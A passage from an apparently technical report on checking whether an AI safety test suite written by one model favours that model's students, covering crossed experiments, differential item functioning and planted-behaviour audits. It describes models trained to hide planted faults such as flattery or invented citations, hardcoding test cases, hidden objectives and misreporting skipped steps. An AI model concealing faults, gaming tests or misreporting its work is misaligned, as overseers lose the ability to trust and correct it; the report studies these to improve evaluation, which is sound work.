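4. Have one outside judge, unrelated to A or B, score every transcript without knowing which student or item author it came from. The judge should apply rules that people wrote. The researchers should check its verdicts against human ones, as Anthropic did for the judge in Bloom.
5. Repeat the training several times, so that one unusual student doesn't decide the result.

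Here is an invented result, showing how often each student acted safely.

| | A's items | B's items |
|---|---|---|
| Student of A | 98% | 93% |
| Student of B | 94% | 97% |

A's student leads by 4 points on A's items, and B's student leads by 4 points on B's items. The average advantage from having one's own teacher write the test is

[(98 − 94) + (97 − 93)] / 2 = 4 points

Both students average 95.5%, but either suite alone would make its author's student look safer. The gap looks larger in failure rates. On A's items, B's student fails three times as often as A's student (6% versus 2%).

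This calculation compares the students on the same items, so a harder suite affects both equally. If one student is safer overall, its lead adds to one of the two differences and reduces the other by the same amount, so it cancels in the average. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, uses similar logic for judges. It takes the gap between a judge's scores for itself and for other models, then subtracts the gap between the same models in other judges' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge overall, but by this measure it favoured itself by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models.

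With 400 independent items per suite, the 95% interval for the 4-point advantage would run from about 2 to 6 points. With 100 items per suite, it would run from about 0 to 8, so the experiment could easily miss an effect of this size.

The four percentages also can't show how much each teacher contributes. They fit a 4-point advantage from each teacher, but they fit equally well if A gives its student 8 points, B gives none, and B's student is actually 4 points safer. A third student that neither teacher trained would separate these cases. Suppose it acts safely 92% of the time on both suites, which suggests that they are equally hard. A's student does 1 point better than that on B's items and 6 points better on A's, so A's items give it 5 extra points. B's student does 2 points better on A's items and 5 points better on B's, so B's items give it 3 extra points.

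The advantage may reflect a real improvement, though perhaps only in the kinds of situation that A writes about. To find the cause, researchers could have an outsider reword the items, or reserve some plots that neither teacher used in training. They could also score the transcripts by A's and B's own rules and see whether the advantage grows. Comparing results item by item would show whether the advantage comes from a few scenarios or from the whole suite.

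A developer with a large model may not be able to afford a second teacher and student of the same size. Smaller students would make the experiment cheaper, but they could exaggerate the effect. In *Preference Leakage*, smaller students generally showed more leakage than larger ones from the same family.

### Why the experiment can't find a blind spot that both teachers share

Suppose a tenth of the relevant situations in real use are of a kind that neither A nor B writes, and both students fail in 40% of them. The table would be the same, because none of its four percentages includes such situations. The average failure rate in the table would still be 4.5%, while the true rate would be 0.9 × 4.5% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 8%.

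The same problem arises if the scoring rules excuse a fault that both students commit. Suppose each student commits it on 3% of the items in each suite, and the judge passes it every time. With correct scoring, the students of A and B would score 95% and 91% on A's items, and 90% and 94% on B's. The average advantage would still be 4 points, because the judge's error raises every score by 3 points.

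An outside judge solves this only if it doesn't accept the same fault. Yue and Vance tested judges from four different developers and found that they rejected many of the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Even when a majority vote of five judges supplied the training rewards, one student lost 85% of the former-state capitals it could previously name, and the other lost 95%.

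A small difference between A and B is therefore ambiguous. GPT-4o and LLaMA may have shown no leakage because neither favours its own students, or because both reward similar things. If A and B were copies of one model, the average advantage would be zero apart from chance, even though they would share every blind spot.

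## Testing items for differential functioning

The crossed experiment measures one average advantage for a whole suite, so it doesn't show whether T's students gain a little on every scenario or a lot on a few. Educational testers look for individual questions that favour one group of test-takers by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). DIF testing can find a few biased scenarios in an otherwise fair suite, but it can miss a bias that all the scenarios share, which is a serious risk when one teacher wrote them all.

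### A biased item and a real difference between groups

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers from two groups who are equal on the construct being measured have different chances of passing it. Psychometricians call a gap in pass rates "impact" when it arises because one group has more of that construct.

Briggs's tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* uses a 31-question mathematics test, taken by 755 female and 745 male students, to show that raw gaps between groups can misidentify which questions function differently. On one question, 54.6% of the male students and 47.0% of the female students were correct, but among students with similar total scores, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. On another question, the female students led by only 3 percentage points, but comparing students with similar total scores showed that the female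 students did better than those scores would predict.

For T's suite, the construct is the tendency to report work truthfully, and a model passes an item by giving a safe response. The focal group, the one under suspicion, contains models that T trained, and the reference group contains models that others trained. The reference models should resemble T's students in size, age and general ability, or one of those differences may look like bias. They also shouldn't have learned from T's outputs, because counting T's students in the reference group would make the bias look smaller.

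If the developer doesn't know which models learned from T, a method in *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) can estimate the groups and the biased items together from the responses. But Wallin and Huang (2026), in their review *Differential Item Functioning*, warn that interpreting these groups requires outside information. The groups might reflect a difference in response style that has nothing to do with T. It is better to start by identifying the models that learned from T through training records or the writing patterns that identify a teacher.

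### The procedure

For T's suite, a DIF analysis would have five steps:

1. **Choose anchors.** These are items that the developer assumes don't favour either group. They should come from authors unrelated to T, and an unrelated judge should score them.
2. **Match the models.** The developer sorts models by their anchor scores, so that each of T's students is compared with others that seem equally honest.
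3. **Estimate the difference.** For each of T's items, the developer compares how often matched models from the two groups respond safely.
4. **Correct for the number of tests.** With 400 items and the usual 5% threshold, about 20 would show a significant difference by chance even if none were biased.
5. **Review the flagged items.** People read the scenarios and transcripts to find out why the groups differ.

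The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common choice for the fourth step. Each item has a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the item were unbiased. The procedure ranks the 400 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k whose p-value is no more than 5% × k/400. It then flags the first k items. To flag 30 items, for example, the 30th p-value must be no more than 0.375%. This keeps the expected share of flagged items that are actually unbiased to about 5%.

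Without a correction, a short list of flagged items may include few that are biased. A simulation in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* suggested that when about 5% of a test's items are flagged, a sizeable proportion of the flags could be false. Raising the threshold would remove some false flags but also miss more biased items.

### A worked Mantel–Haenszel example

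Holland and Thayer's *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (1986) discussed how to study item bias with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, an existing method for contingency tables. By the time of Dorans and Holland's *DIF Detection and Description* (1992), the Educational Testing Service, the American organisation behind the GRE exam, had adopted the procedure for detecting differential item functioning (DIF).

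The table gives invented results for one of T's scenarios. The developer has split the models into a lower and an upper stratum by anchor score. For now, each response comes from a different model.

| Anchor score | Others, safe | Others, unsafe | T's students, safe | T's students, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower stratum | 120 | 80 | 160 | 40 |
| Upper stratum | 160 | 40 | 180 | 20 |

In the lower stratum, the odds of a safe response are 120 to 80, or 1.5, for the other models and 160 to 40, or 4, for T's students. Dividing 1.5 by 4 gives an odds ratio of 0.375. In the upper stratum, the odds are 4 and 9, so the ratio is 0.44. An unbiased item would have a ratio of about 1 in both strata.

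The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the strata into a common odds ratio. For each stratum, it multiplies the others' safe responses by the students' unsafe ones and divides by the number of responses in that stratum. It adds up the results, then divides them by the corresponding sum for the students' safe and the others' unsafe responses:

(120 × 40/400 + 160 × 20/400) / (160 × 80/400 + 180 × 40/400) = (12 + 8) / (32 + 18) = 0.4

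ETS converts this ratio to a scale on which zero means no difference and a positive number means that the item favours the focal group:

Δ = −2.35 ln(0.4) = +2.15

Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, set out the rules that turn Δ into three classes:

| ETS class | Rule |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | Δ is smaller than 1 in size, or not significantly different from zero |
| B, intermediate | Δ meets neither the rule for A nor the rule for C |
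| C, large | Δ is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1 |

The standard error of Δ is about 0.42, so the estimate is 2.7 standard errors above 1 and the item falls in class C. With a quarter of the data in the same proportions, Δ would still be 2.15, but its standard error would double to about 0.85. The estimate would then be only 1.4 standard errors above 1, so the item would drop to class B.

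A biased item is just as biased when the sample is smaller, but the developer has less evidence of the bias. *DIF detection* summarises a 1989 comparison in which the Mantel–Haenszel method detected differences between male and female test-takers in groups of 1,000, but no longer detected them after the researchers randomly cut the groups to 100. The developer should therefore report Δ and its standard error as well as the class.

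The method also works best when the advantage is similar at every level of honesty. Suppose the upper stratum were reversed, with 180 safe and 20 unsafe responses from the other models and 160 safe and 40 unsafe responses from T's students. The advantage in one stratum would partly cancel the disadvantage in the other, giving a common odds ratio of 0.75 and a Δ of +0.68, which is negligible. Logistic regression can detect this pattern if it includes a term that lets the gap between groups change with the anchor score.

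### When the test-takers are a handful of models

In a school exam, the 800 responses in the worked example would come from 800 pupils. Finding enough models is harder, particularly for T's group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) mentions a public leaderboard with more than 4,500 models, so there are plenty of candidates for the reference group. But T may have trained only a few models.

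Running each model many times does not replace testing more models. S might pass a scenario in one run and fail it in the next, so 200 runs help measure how often S passes, but not how often another of T's students would. If S had learned to quote logs in full from a source other than T, it might pass a scenario in nearly every run. The table would then contain nearly 200 passes that look like evidence about T but come from a quirk of S.

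Repeated responses from one model are correlated, like the votes of correlated judges, so Kohli's formula applies here too. With m responses per model, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two responses from the same model, compared with responses from other models in the same group and stratum. Suppose the 400 responses in each group came from eight models run 50 times each, and ρ is 0.2. The factor is 10.8, so the 400 responses carry about as much information as 37 independent ones. The standard error of Δ rises from 0.42 to about 1.4. An estimate of 2.15 is no longer significantly different from zero, so the ETS rules put the item in class A, "negligible". More runs per model would hardly help, because with eight models and this correlation the effective number of independent responses cannot exceed 40.

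A permutation test avoids the problem by treating each model as one test-taker. The developer averages each model's runs, then calculates how often randomly reassigning the group labels would produce a gap as large as the real one. With three students of T and three other models, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 5%. To test 400 items separately with the strictest common correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 400, the developer would need at least eight models in each group. That minimum applies when the developer tests only for an advantage to T's students, and shuffling labels within strata would require more models.

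The developer can reduce the number of tests by combining related items. If T wrote ten variations on each of 40 plots, testing the plots instead of the scenarios would lower the minimum to six models in each group. Wallin and Huang describe SIBTEST, a method that compares groups on such bundles of items. But one badly biased scenario could go unnoticed among nine fair ones.

Rare failures make the shortage worse. Suppose matched models from the other group pass an item 95% of the time and T's students pass it 98% of the time. The odds of passing are about 2.6 times as high for T's students, which gives a Δ of 2.2. But with so few failures to compare, that estimate would qualify as large only if each group had about 700 independent models. Maeda and Lu say a DIF analysis of school tests needs at least hundreds of test-takers in each group for each item. They had results from more than 1,300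 male and 1,300 female students per item on average.

Testing individual scenarios is therefore most practical where models fail often. For rare failures, the developer can treat all of T's items as one bundle and compare it with the anchors. But if S is the only student, even this comparison can't separate T's influence from the peculiarities of S. Training several cheaper students, as in the crossed experiment, would help separate them.

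### Why T's own total score can hide the bias

Since anchors are hard to obtain, a developer might instead match models on their total scores for T's 400 scenarios, as school testers often match pupils on their total exam scores. This works if most items are fair, but it can fail completely if all the items have the same bias.

The Rasch model, a version of the item response model in which all items discriminate equally well, shows why. For T's suite, θ is a model's honesty and β is an item's difficulty, and the logarithm of the odds of a safe response is simply θ − β. Now suppose that every item T wrote gives T's students an extra advantage δ, perhaps because they recognise T's plots. For them, the log-odds become

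θ + δ − β

The data depend only on the sum θ + δ. If the other models pass an item 95% of the time and T's students pass it 98% of the time, the difference in log-odds is 0.95. T's students could be more honest by 0.95 and the items fair, or both groups could be equally honest and T's items could add 0.95 to the log-odds of T's students. Both explanations give the same probability to every possible set of results on T's 400 items, so no analysis of those results can distinguish them.

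The same algebra shows what happens when the developer matches on the total. Write xᵢ = 1 if a model passes item i and xᵢ = 0 if it fails, and let r be the number of items it passes. For one of T's students, the probability of a particular pattern of passes and failures is

e^(r(θ + δ)) × e^(−Σxᵢβᵢ) / Π(1 + e^(θ + δ − βᵢ))

All patterns with the same total r share the first factor and the denominator. To find the probability of one pattern among models with that total, divide by the sum over all patterns that have it. The shared parts cancel, which leaves

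e^(−Σxᵢβᵢ) / Σ e^(−Σxᵢβᵢ)

where the outer sum in the denominator runs over every pattern with total r. Neither θ nor δ appears. Among models with the same total, T's students and the others therefore have the same chance of passing each item. The expected odds ratio is 1 and Δ is zero. Yet an advantage of 0.95 in log-odds is equivalent to a Δ of 2.2. All 400 items could have a large bias by ETS's standard, and apart from chance the analysis would flag none of them.

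If bias in T's items helps S pass 392 scenarios, the developer will compare S with more honest models that passed 392 without help. Briggs makes the same point about school tests: if every item is biased against a group, no score from the test itself can separate the bias from a real difference.

In *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) describe a more general version of the problem. When items discriminate to different degrees, a group's advantage likewise cannot be detected if its size on each item is proportional to that item's discrimination. With at least three items and very large groups, this is the only ambiguity in their model.

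A DIF analysis can therefore partly detect an uneven bias. If T's students gain 0.5 on most scenarios and 2.0 on a few, the analysis can detect the 1.5 difference. Differences between pairs of items don't depend on the hidden shift, although Wallin and Huang point out that such a difference doesn't show which of the two items is biased. Analyzing T's suite alone can show the developer that the advantage is larger on some scenarios than on others, but it can't rule out an advantage on all of them.

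### Choosing anchors that can reveal it

Anchors measure honesty without T's scenarios, so they can show whether T's students are more honest or T's items favour them. Suppose the other models pass 95% of both T's items and the anchors. If T's students pass 98% of T's items but only 95% of the anchors, the groups look equally honest, and T's items appear to add 0.95 to the students' log-odds of passing. If T's students also pass 98% of the anchors, they look more honest, and there is no sign that T's items favour them.

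This reasoning depends on the anchors being fair. If they give T's students an advantage ε, the analysis estimates δ − ε instead of δ. An author that learned from T might use the same plots as T, and a judge that learned from T might be lenient towards T's students on every item. In either case ε could be close to δ, and the analysis would show little or no bias. If a second teacher, which had trained the reference group, wrote the anchors, they might favour that group. ε would then be negative, and the analysis would overestimate the bias. The author and the judge should therefore be unrelated to both groups.

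Wallin and Huang give an example of how one bad anchor distorts results. The log-odds differences between two groups on five items are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so three items are fair and two favour the focal group. If an analyst uses the fifth item as the anchor, its difference becomes zero by assumption. The differences on the other four become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.2, and the focal group's estimated average rises by 0.8. The three fair items now look biased against that group.

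Several methods look for the fair items automatically. Some start with every item as an anchor, remove those that look biased, and repeat until the set stops changing. Others look for the explanation with the least total bias, measured as the sum of the sizes of the differences. Chen and colleagues show that, under the Rasch model, this second approach identifies the right answer if more than half the items are fair. They consider that assumption reasonable in educational testing, where experts expect to revise or remove only a few questions.

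A program that picks the explanation with the least total bias could be badly wrong for T. Suppose T's 400 items each favour T's students by 0.95, and the developer adds 100 fair items. The correct explanation has a total bias of 400 × 0.95 = 380. But the data also fit an explanation in which T's items are fair and T's students are more honest by 0.95. The 100 outside items would then appear biased against T's students, for a total of only 100 × 0.95 = 95. The program would choose this explanation and flag the 100 fair items instead of T's 400 biased ones.

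The developer should therefore name the anchors in advance and explain why T is unlikely to have influenced them. Wallin and Huang still list widespread bias in one direction as an unsolved problem for methods that don't use known anchors. They recommend reporting how much the results change under different plausible assumptions. For T's suite, that could mean repeating the analysis with anchors from two separate sources. If one set gives an advantage of 0.9 and the other gives 0.2, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, at least one set is biased or the two are measuring different things. Agreement between the sets is less informative, because both could have the same bias.

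The number of anchors also matters, because a score on only ten is a rough measure of a model's honesty. If T's students are more honest on average, those with a low score are more likely than other models with the same score to have scored low by chance. Matching on that score would then compare T's students with less honest models, which could make a fair item appear to favour T's students. More anchors reduce this error, but each one is another item that might be biased.

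### What a flagged item leaves open

Even with good anchors, DIF doesn't explain why the groups differ. Maeda and Lu trained a language model to predict DIF from the wording of about 42,000 English and mathematics items, then looked for the words that influenced its predictions. Many belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. Removing the items on those topics would have made the test less complete without making it fairer.

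T's suite could have a similar problem. Suppose T's students do unusually well on the 70 scenarios where a model might report a figure that the data doesn't support. They may have become more careful with figures in general, or they may only recognise how T writes such scenarios. Having an outsider reword the scenarios, as in the crossed experiment, would help show which explanation is right.

The anchors could also be too narrow. If none of them involves figures, T's students could match other models on the anchors and still be more honest about figures. All 70 scenarios might then show DIF even though each is fair. An anchor set should therefore cover the same parts of the construct as the items it is used to check.

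Transcripts can help explain why a scenario was flagged. Educational researchers have begun using response times and sequences of actions to see how different groups approach a question, and an agent's tool calls provide similar information. A developer might find that T's students open the full log more often on the flagged scenarios. But Wallin and Huang caution that a gap shrinking after an analyst accounts for such behaviour doesn't prove that the behaviour caused the gap.

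Before deciding what to do with a flagged item, the developer should estimate its effect on the result. The expected change in a total score is the sum of the differences in pass rates between matched models. If 30 scenarios each raise S's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, S gains about three passes. Without those passes, S would be expected to fail 11 scenarios instead of 8, or about 2.8% instead of 2%. Deleting the 30 scenarios would remove that advantage, but it might also remove the only coverage of some kind of misreporting. The developer could instead keep them for finding faults in S and leave them out of comparisons with other models.

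Like the crossed experiment, DIF analysis can't find faults in situations the suite leaves out, or faults that both groups share. If T's students and the other models are equally likely to omit skipped steps from their summaries, the odds ratio is 1, regardless of how often they do it.

### Applications to language models

Researchers have begun applying these ideas to language models, often under the name of measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues call a test invariant if people or models at the same level of the construct have the same distribution of responses regardless of group. An item with DIF violates this condition. Sühr and colleagues argue that comparisons between groups, including different language models, are valid only if the test is invariant.

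Personality tests written for people have failed this requirement when given to models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises several such experiments. In 2023, Dorner and colleagues gave a standard questionnaire to three models, which tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. The answers didn't have the five-trait structure found in people, even where the usual measure of internal consistency was good. In 2025, Xie and colleagues reported that scores shifted by 5% to 20% between translations of the same item.

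Differences also appear between language models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines models that answer a personality questionnaire as if they were particular people, and compares the items' loadings, which measure how strongly each answer depends on the trait. When the models received demographic information about the people they imitated, between 16 and 22 of the 44 items had significantly different loadings in each of six pairs of models. If alignment items varied as much, the same score could mean different things for S and for a model from another company. But they may not, because a personality questionnaire is very different from a test of what an agent does with a failed check.

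Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) looked for DIF in capability tests on a larger scale. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, they gave about 100 models translated versions of a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. They checked whether each question became harder or easier in translation than the overall difficulty of that language would predict. Their anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty rankings varied least between languages. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

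| Test | Languages compared with English | Average share of tested items with DIF | Range across languages | Average shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 10 | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | 6 | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 |

Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the question's difficulty. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the affected questions. They didn't test whether questions also became better or worse at separating strong models from weak ones, because that property was too unstable across languages to provide anchors.

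Dhar and colleagues compared languages, so the same models could take both versions of a test. T's developer has to compare models trained by T with other models, which makes matching harder. The study's way of choosing anchors would also be unsafe for T's suite, because it deliberately treats a shift that affects all the questions as part of the language's overall difficulty. If the developer picked the most stable of T's scenarios as anchors, the method would count an advantage common to all of them as honesty.

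## Testing the suite against known misbehaviour and outside evidence

If T's students and all the other models share a fault, comparing them won't reveal it. To find out whether T's suite would detect such a fault, the developer needs a model that misbehaves in a known way, or a measure of misbehaviour that doesn't depend on the suite. Researchers can train or instruct a model to misbehave, or they can use tests by other authors and records of what models did in real use.

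### Planting a behaviour the tester knows about

A planted-behaviour model is one that researchers have deliberately given a known bad behaviour. T's developer could train a copy of S to report skipped steps as done, then run the 400 scenarios on both S and the copy. If the copy fails no more often than S, the suite can't detect that behaviour, and S's low failure rate is no evidence that S lacks it.

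Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, ran this kind of check on Anthropic's tool of that name, which builds a suite in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads a description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and writes a fuller account of what to measure.
2. **Ideation.** It invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and an example of how the behaviour might appear.
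3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and simulates the tools, adapting to the tested model's replies as it tries to bring the behaviour out.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a second judge writes a report on the whole suite.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

The researchers used system prompts to plant ten "quirks" in Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7. For each quirk, Bloom held 50 conversations with the prompted model and 50 with the ordinary one, and the researchers repeated this three times. Neither the simulated user nor the judge saw the system prompt. The two versions scored clearly differently on every quirk except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the prompted one. According to Anthropic, the rate of defending the dignity of inanimate objects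 rose from near 0% in the ordinary model to about 70% in the prompted one, and the rate of hardcoding test cases (writing a program that returns the expected answers without solving the problem) rose from about 39% to about 87%.

Ten quirks is a small sample. With nine detected, the exact 95% interval for the underlying detection rate runs from roughly 55% to 99.7%, assuming the quirks are a random draw from some larger set. Leaving out self-promotion gives nine out of nine, but the interval still starts at about 66%.

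Bloom also had the advantage of working from the same description that was used to instruct each planted model. The experiment therefore shows that Bloom can usually bring out and recognise a behaviour described to it. It doesn't show whether Bloom would have tested for that behaviour without the description, which is the main worry about T.

### The judge, the scenario writer and the simulated user

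Gupta and colleagues checked the judge separately by scoring 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, the highest of 11 judge models, while GPT-5's had a correlation of 0.47. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1 is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying Claude models' mistakes, which probably helped those models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed more closely with Opus 4.1, a related model (0.85), than with the human scores (0.75).

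A Spearman correlation measures only how similarly two raters rank the transcripts. If the judge took three points off every score, the correlation would still be 0.86, but the judge would miss many of the transcripts that people rated 7 or more. T's developer should therefore also count how many failures the judge misses. This is particularly important for a test of misreporting, where the judge has to establish whether a task was really completed, because Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is less suitable for such cases.

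Next, the researchers varied the scenario writer by having four models each write 100 questions for a test of political bias. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral. Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant, and Kimi K2 wrote the most with a conservative slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. None of the four wrote many cultural questions, the third type the researchers had defined. Replacing one model with another would have changed the suite's emphasis without filling that gap.

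The choice of simulated user also affected the scores. In another experiment, the researchers kept Opus 4.1's scenarios and its role as judge, but had four different models play the user. One planted model was supposed to become much more peppy as a conversation went on. The planted and ordinary versions scored about 1 point apart on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, and about 6 points apart with the other models. A detection rate therefore depends on the whole pipeline, so T's developer would have to measure it again after changing any part.

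### When the tester doesn't know the behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, in which an investigator has to work out what the planted behaviour is. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Two of the four copies learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour. Claude models generated both kinds of material.

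Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them to conceal the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate answers from which another model had removed the confessions. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and hid the behaviours better.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if a classifier matched any of the ten to the right answer. It made 16 attempts per model with each of 13 sets of tools, including these:

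| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from 106 ready-made test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings that the model had to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts that made the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
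| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second model wrote the varied inputs. When the investigator wrote its own inputs, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, at about 35%. Much of the gain therefore came from supplying many different inputs.

The ready-made scenarios are the closest thing in the study to a fixed suite whose author didn't know the planted behaviour. They came from Petri, another Anthropic tool, and largely concerned opportunities for serious sabotage. They helped the investigator identify some behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, which it found in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone. But a suite can also draw attention away from a fault it doesn't cover. With the scenarios, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared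 with 60 using chat alone. In attempts where it read the scenario results, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those attempts it used its questions to test ideas from the scenarios.

The training method also made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and concealed their behaviour through supervised fine-tuning. On models that had learned from demonstrations and concealed it through KTO, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary chat. If T's suite caught a planted fault, the developer would know only that it can catch that fault when it is planted in that way. The same fault might be harder to find if S had acquired it gradually in ordinary training.

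Some of the difference may have a simpler cause. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) points out that AuditBench didn't explicitly hold the strength of a behaviour equal across its versions, and a weaker behaviour is harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues measured strength and found that all 56 models showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did. But they reused the pipeline that had generated the demonstrations, so Claude wrote both the training and test scenarios for half of the models, much as T did for S. Those models may have shown the behaviour more readily in familiar kinds of scenario than they would elsewhere. The study included no scenarios from another author that could test this.

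### Side effects of planting

Training a model to misbehave can also damage it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 "model organisms" (models with planted behaviours) that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example when deciding whether to buy a car. The models' scores were 86% of the original model's for general chat quality and 47% for how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining the models with preference pairs instead of example answers repaired much of the damage. It also made one auditing tool, which reads a model's internal activations, better at identifying the hidden rule, mainly in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

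Training a copy of S to be dishonest could also confuse it. The copy may then fail scenarios in T's suite because it misreads the logs, and the developer would wrongly credit the suite with detecting dishonesty. Training another copy on the same amount of harmless material would show how many failures the training causes by itself.

Wang and colleagues also reduce the damage by averaging the weights of the two models:

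W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Here W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the planted one, and q is between 0 and 1. For a stricter test, T's developer could use this formula to make copies of S with q at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If scenarios by an outside author confirm that misreporting increases with q, failures on T's suite should increase too. A suite that detects misreporting only at q = 1 would probably miss a mild habit, which is more likely than a blatant one to have survived training.

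### Who chooses the fault

Somebody has to think of a behaviour before it can be planted. If T or the staff who brief it choose the faults to plant, they will draw on the same ideas that went into the training and the scenarios. T's suite could then catch every planted fault and still miss a fault in a blind spot that T shares with S.

The developer can reduce this problem by having people or models outside T's pipeline choose and plant the faults without telling the item author. Researchers already do something similar in auditing games. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes one by Marks and colleagues, in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and not reveal it. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, but the one without access to the training data did not. T's suite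 has the same limitation, since it can only test what S does.

Researchers can also plant a fault without specifying every form it will take. Training a model on narrow examples of harmful behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used models trained this way to check a multiple-choice test of misalignment, and the models gave misaligned answers substantially more often. This is better evidence of the test's validity than detecting only the behaviour in the training examples, although a test can detect a general worsening and still miss particular faults.

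For T's suite, a blind trial could run as follows:

1. T finishes its 400 scenarios, and the developer freezes them.
2. Outsiders who haven't read the scenarios choose ten ways of misreporting. T separately names ten of its own.
3. The outsiders plant each fault in a separate copy of S, using training material that T didn't write. They confirm with their own scenarios that each copy has the fault.
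4. The developer runs T's suite on all 20 copies. S failed 8 scenarios, so the developer decides in advance to count a fault as caught if its copy fails at least 20.

Suppose the suite catches nine of T's ten faults and three of the outsiders' ten. If it detected both sets equally well, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The 30% catch rate on the outsiders' faults is a better guide to the faults that remain in S after T's training, because the 90% rate measures how well the suite detects faults T can think of.

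The 90% figure would therefore make a pass look far too reassuring. The 30% figure is also uncertain, because it is based on only ten faults and its interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the chance of a fault was 20% before testing, as in the earlier example, it could be anywhere from 8% to 19% after a pass.

The outsiders will overlook some faults too, and they can only plant faults that someone has imagined. The trial can still show that T misses things other people notice. That would be enough to reject a claim that S is entirely free of the fault.

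### Comparing constructs and authors

The developer can also check T's suite without planting misbehaviour, by seeing whether its results agree with those of other tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that either can produce differences in scores. Separating their effects requires at least two traits and two methods.

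In a study of schoolchildren published in 1934, pupils' ratings of one another's honesty correlated 0.74 with their ratings of one another's courtesy, but only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The pupils' scores depended far more on how the researchers measured a trait than on which trait they measured.

For T's suite, the method to vary is who writes the items. T writes one suite on misreporting and another on flattery, and outsiders write their own suite on each topic. The developer runs all four suites on a range of models and correlates the scores. The table shows two invented results.

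| Suites compared | If scores mostly reflect the construct | If scores mostly reflect the author |
|---|---|---|
| T's misreporting and the outsiders' misreporting | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| T's misreporting and T's flattery | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| T's misreporting and the outsiders' flattery | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. The correlation in the first row should be well above zero, which is convergent evidence. It should also be higher than the correlations in the second and third rows, which is discriminant evidence. Finally, the constructs should be related in the same way whichever method measures them, though checking this requires at least three constructs. In the last column, the first correlation is well above zero and slightly higher than the third, but not higher than the second. Models that do well on one of T's suites do well on the other, perhaps because T trained some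 of them.

The developer needs many models for this. With ten, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.13 to 0.92.

The outside authors also have to be different enough from T. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, where agreement shows reliability if the methods are very similar and validity if they are very different. For example, Bloom ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves, and the order matched that of an earlier Anthropic test. But the researchers had given Bloom examples in the earlier test's format, so the agreement shows mainly that the result is repeatable. If T and the outside authors both leave out multi-day jobs, their suites could agree closely and both be wrong about S.

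### What agreement between safety tests looks like in practice

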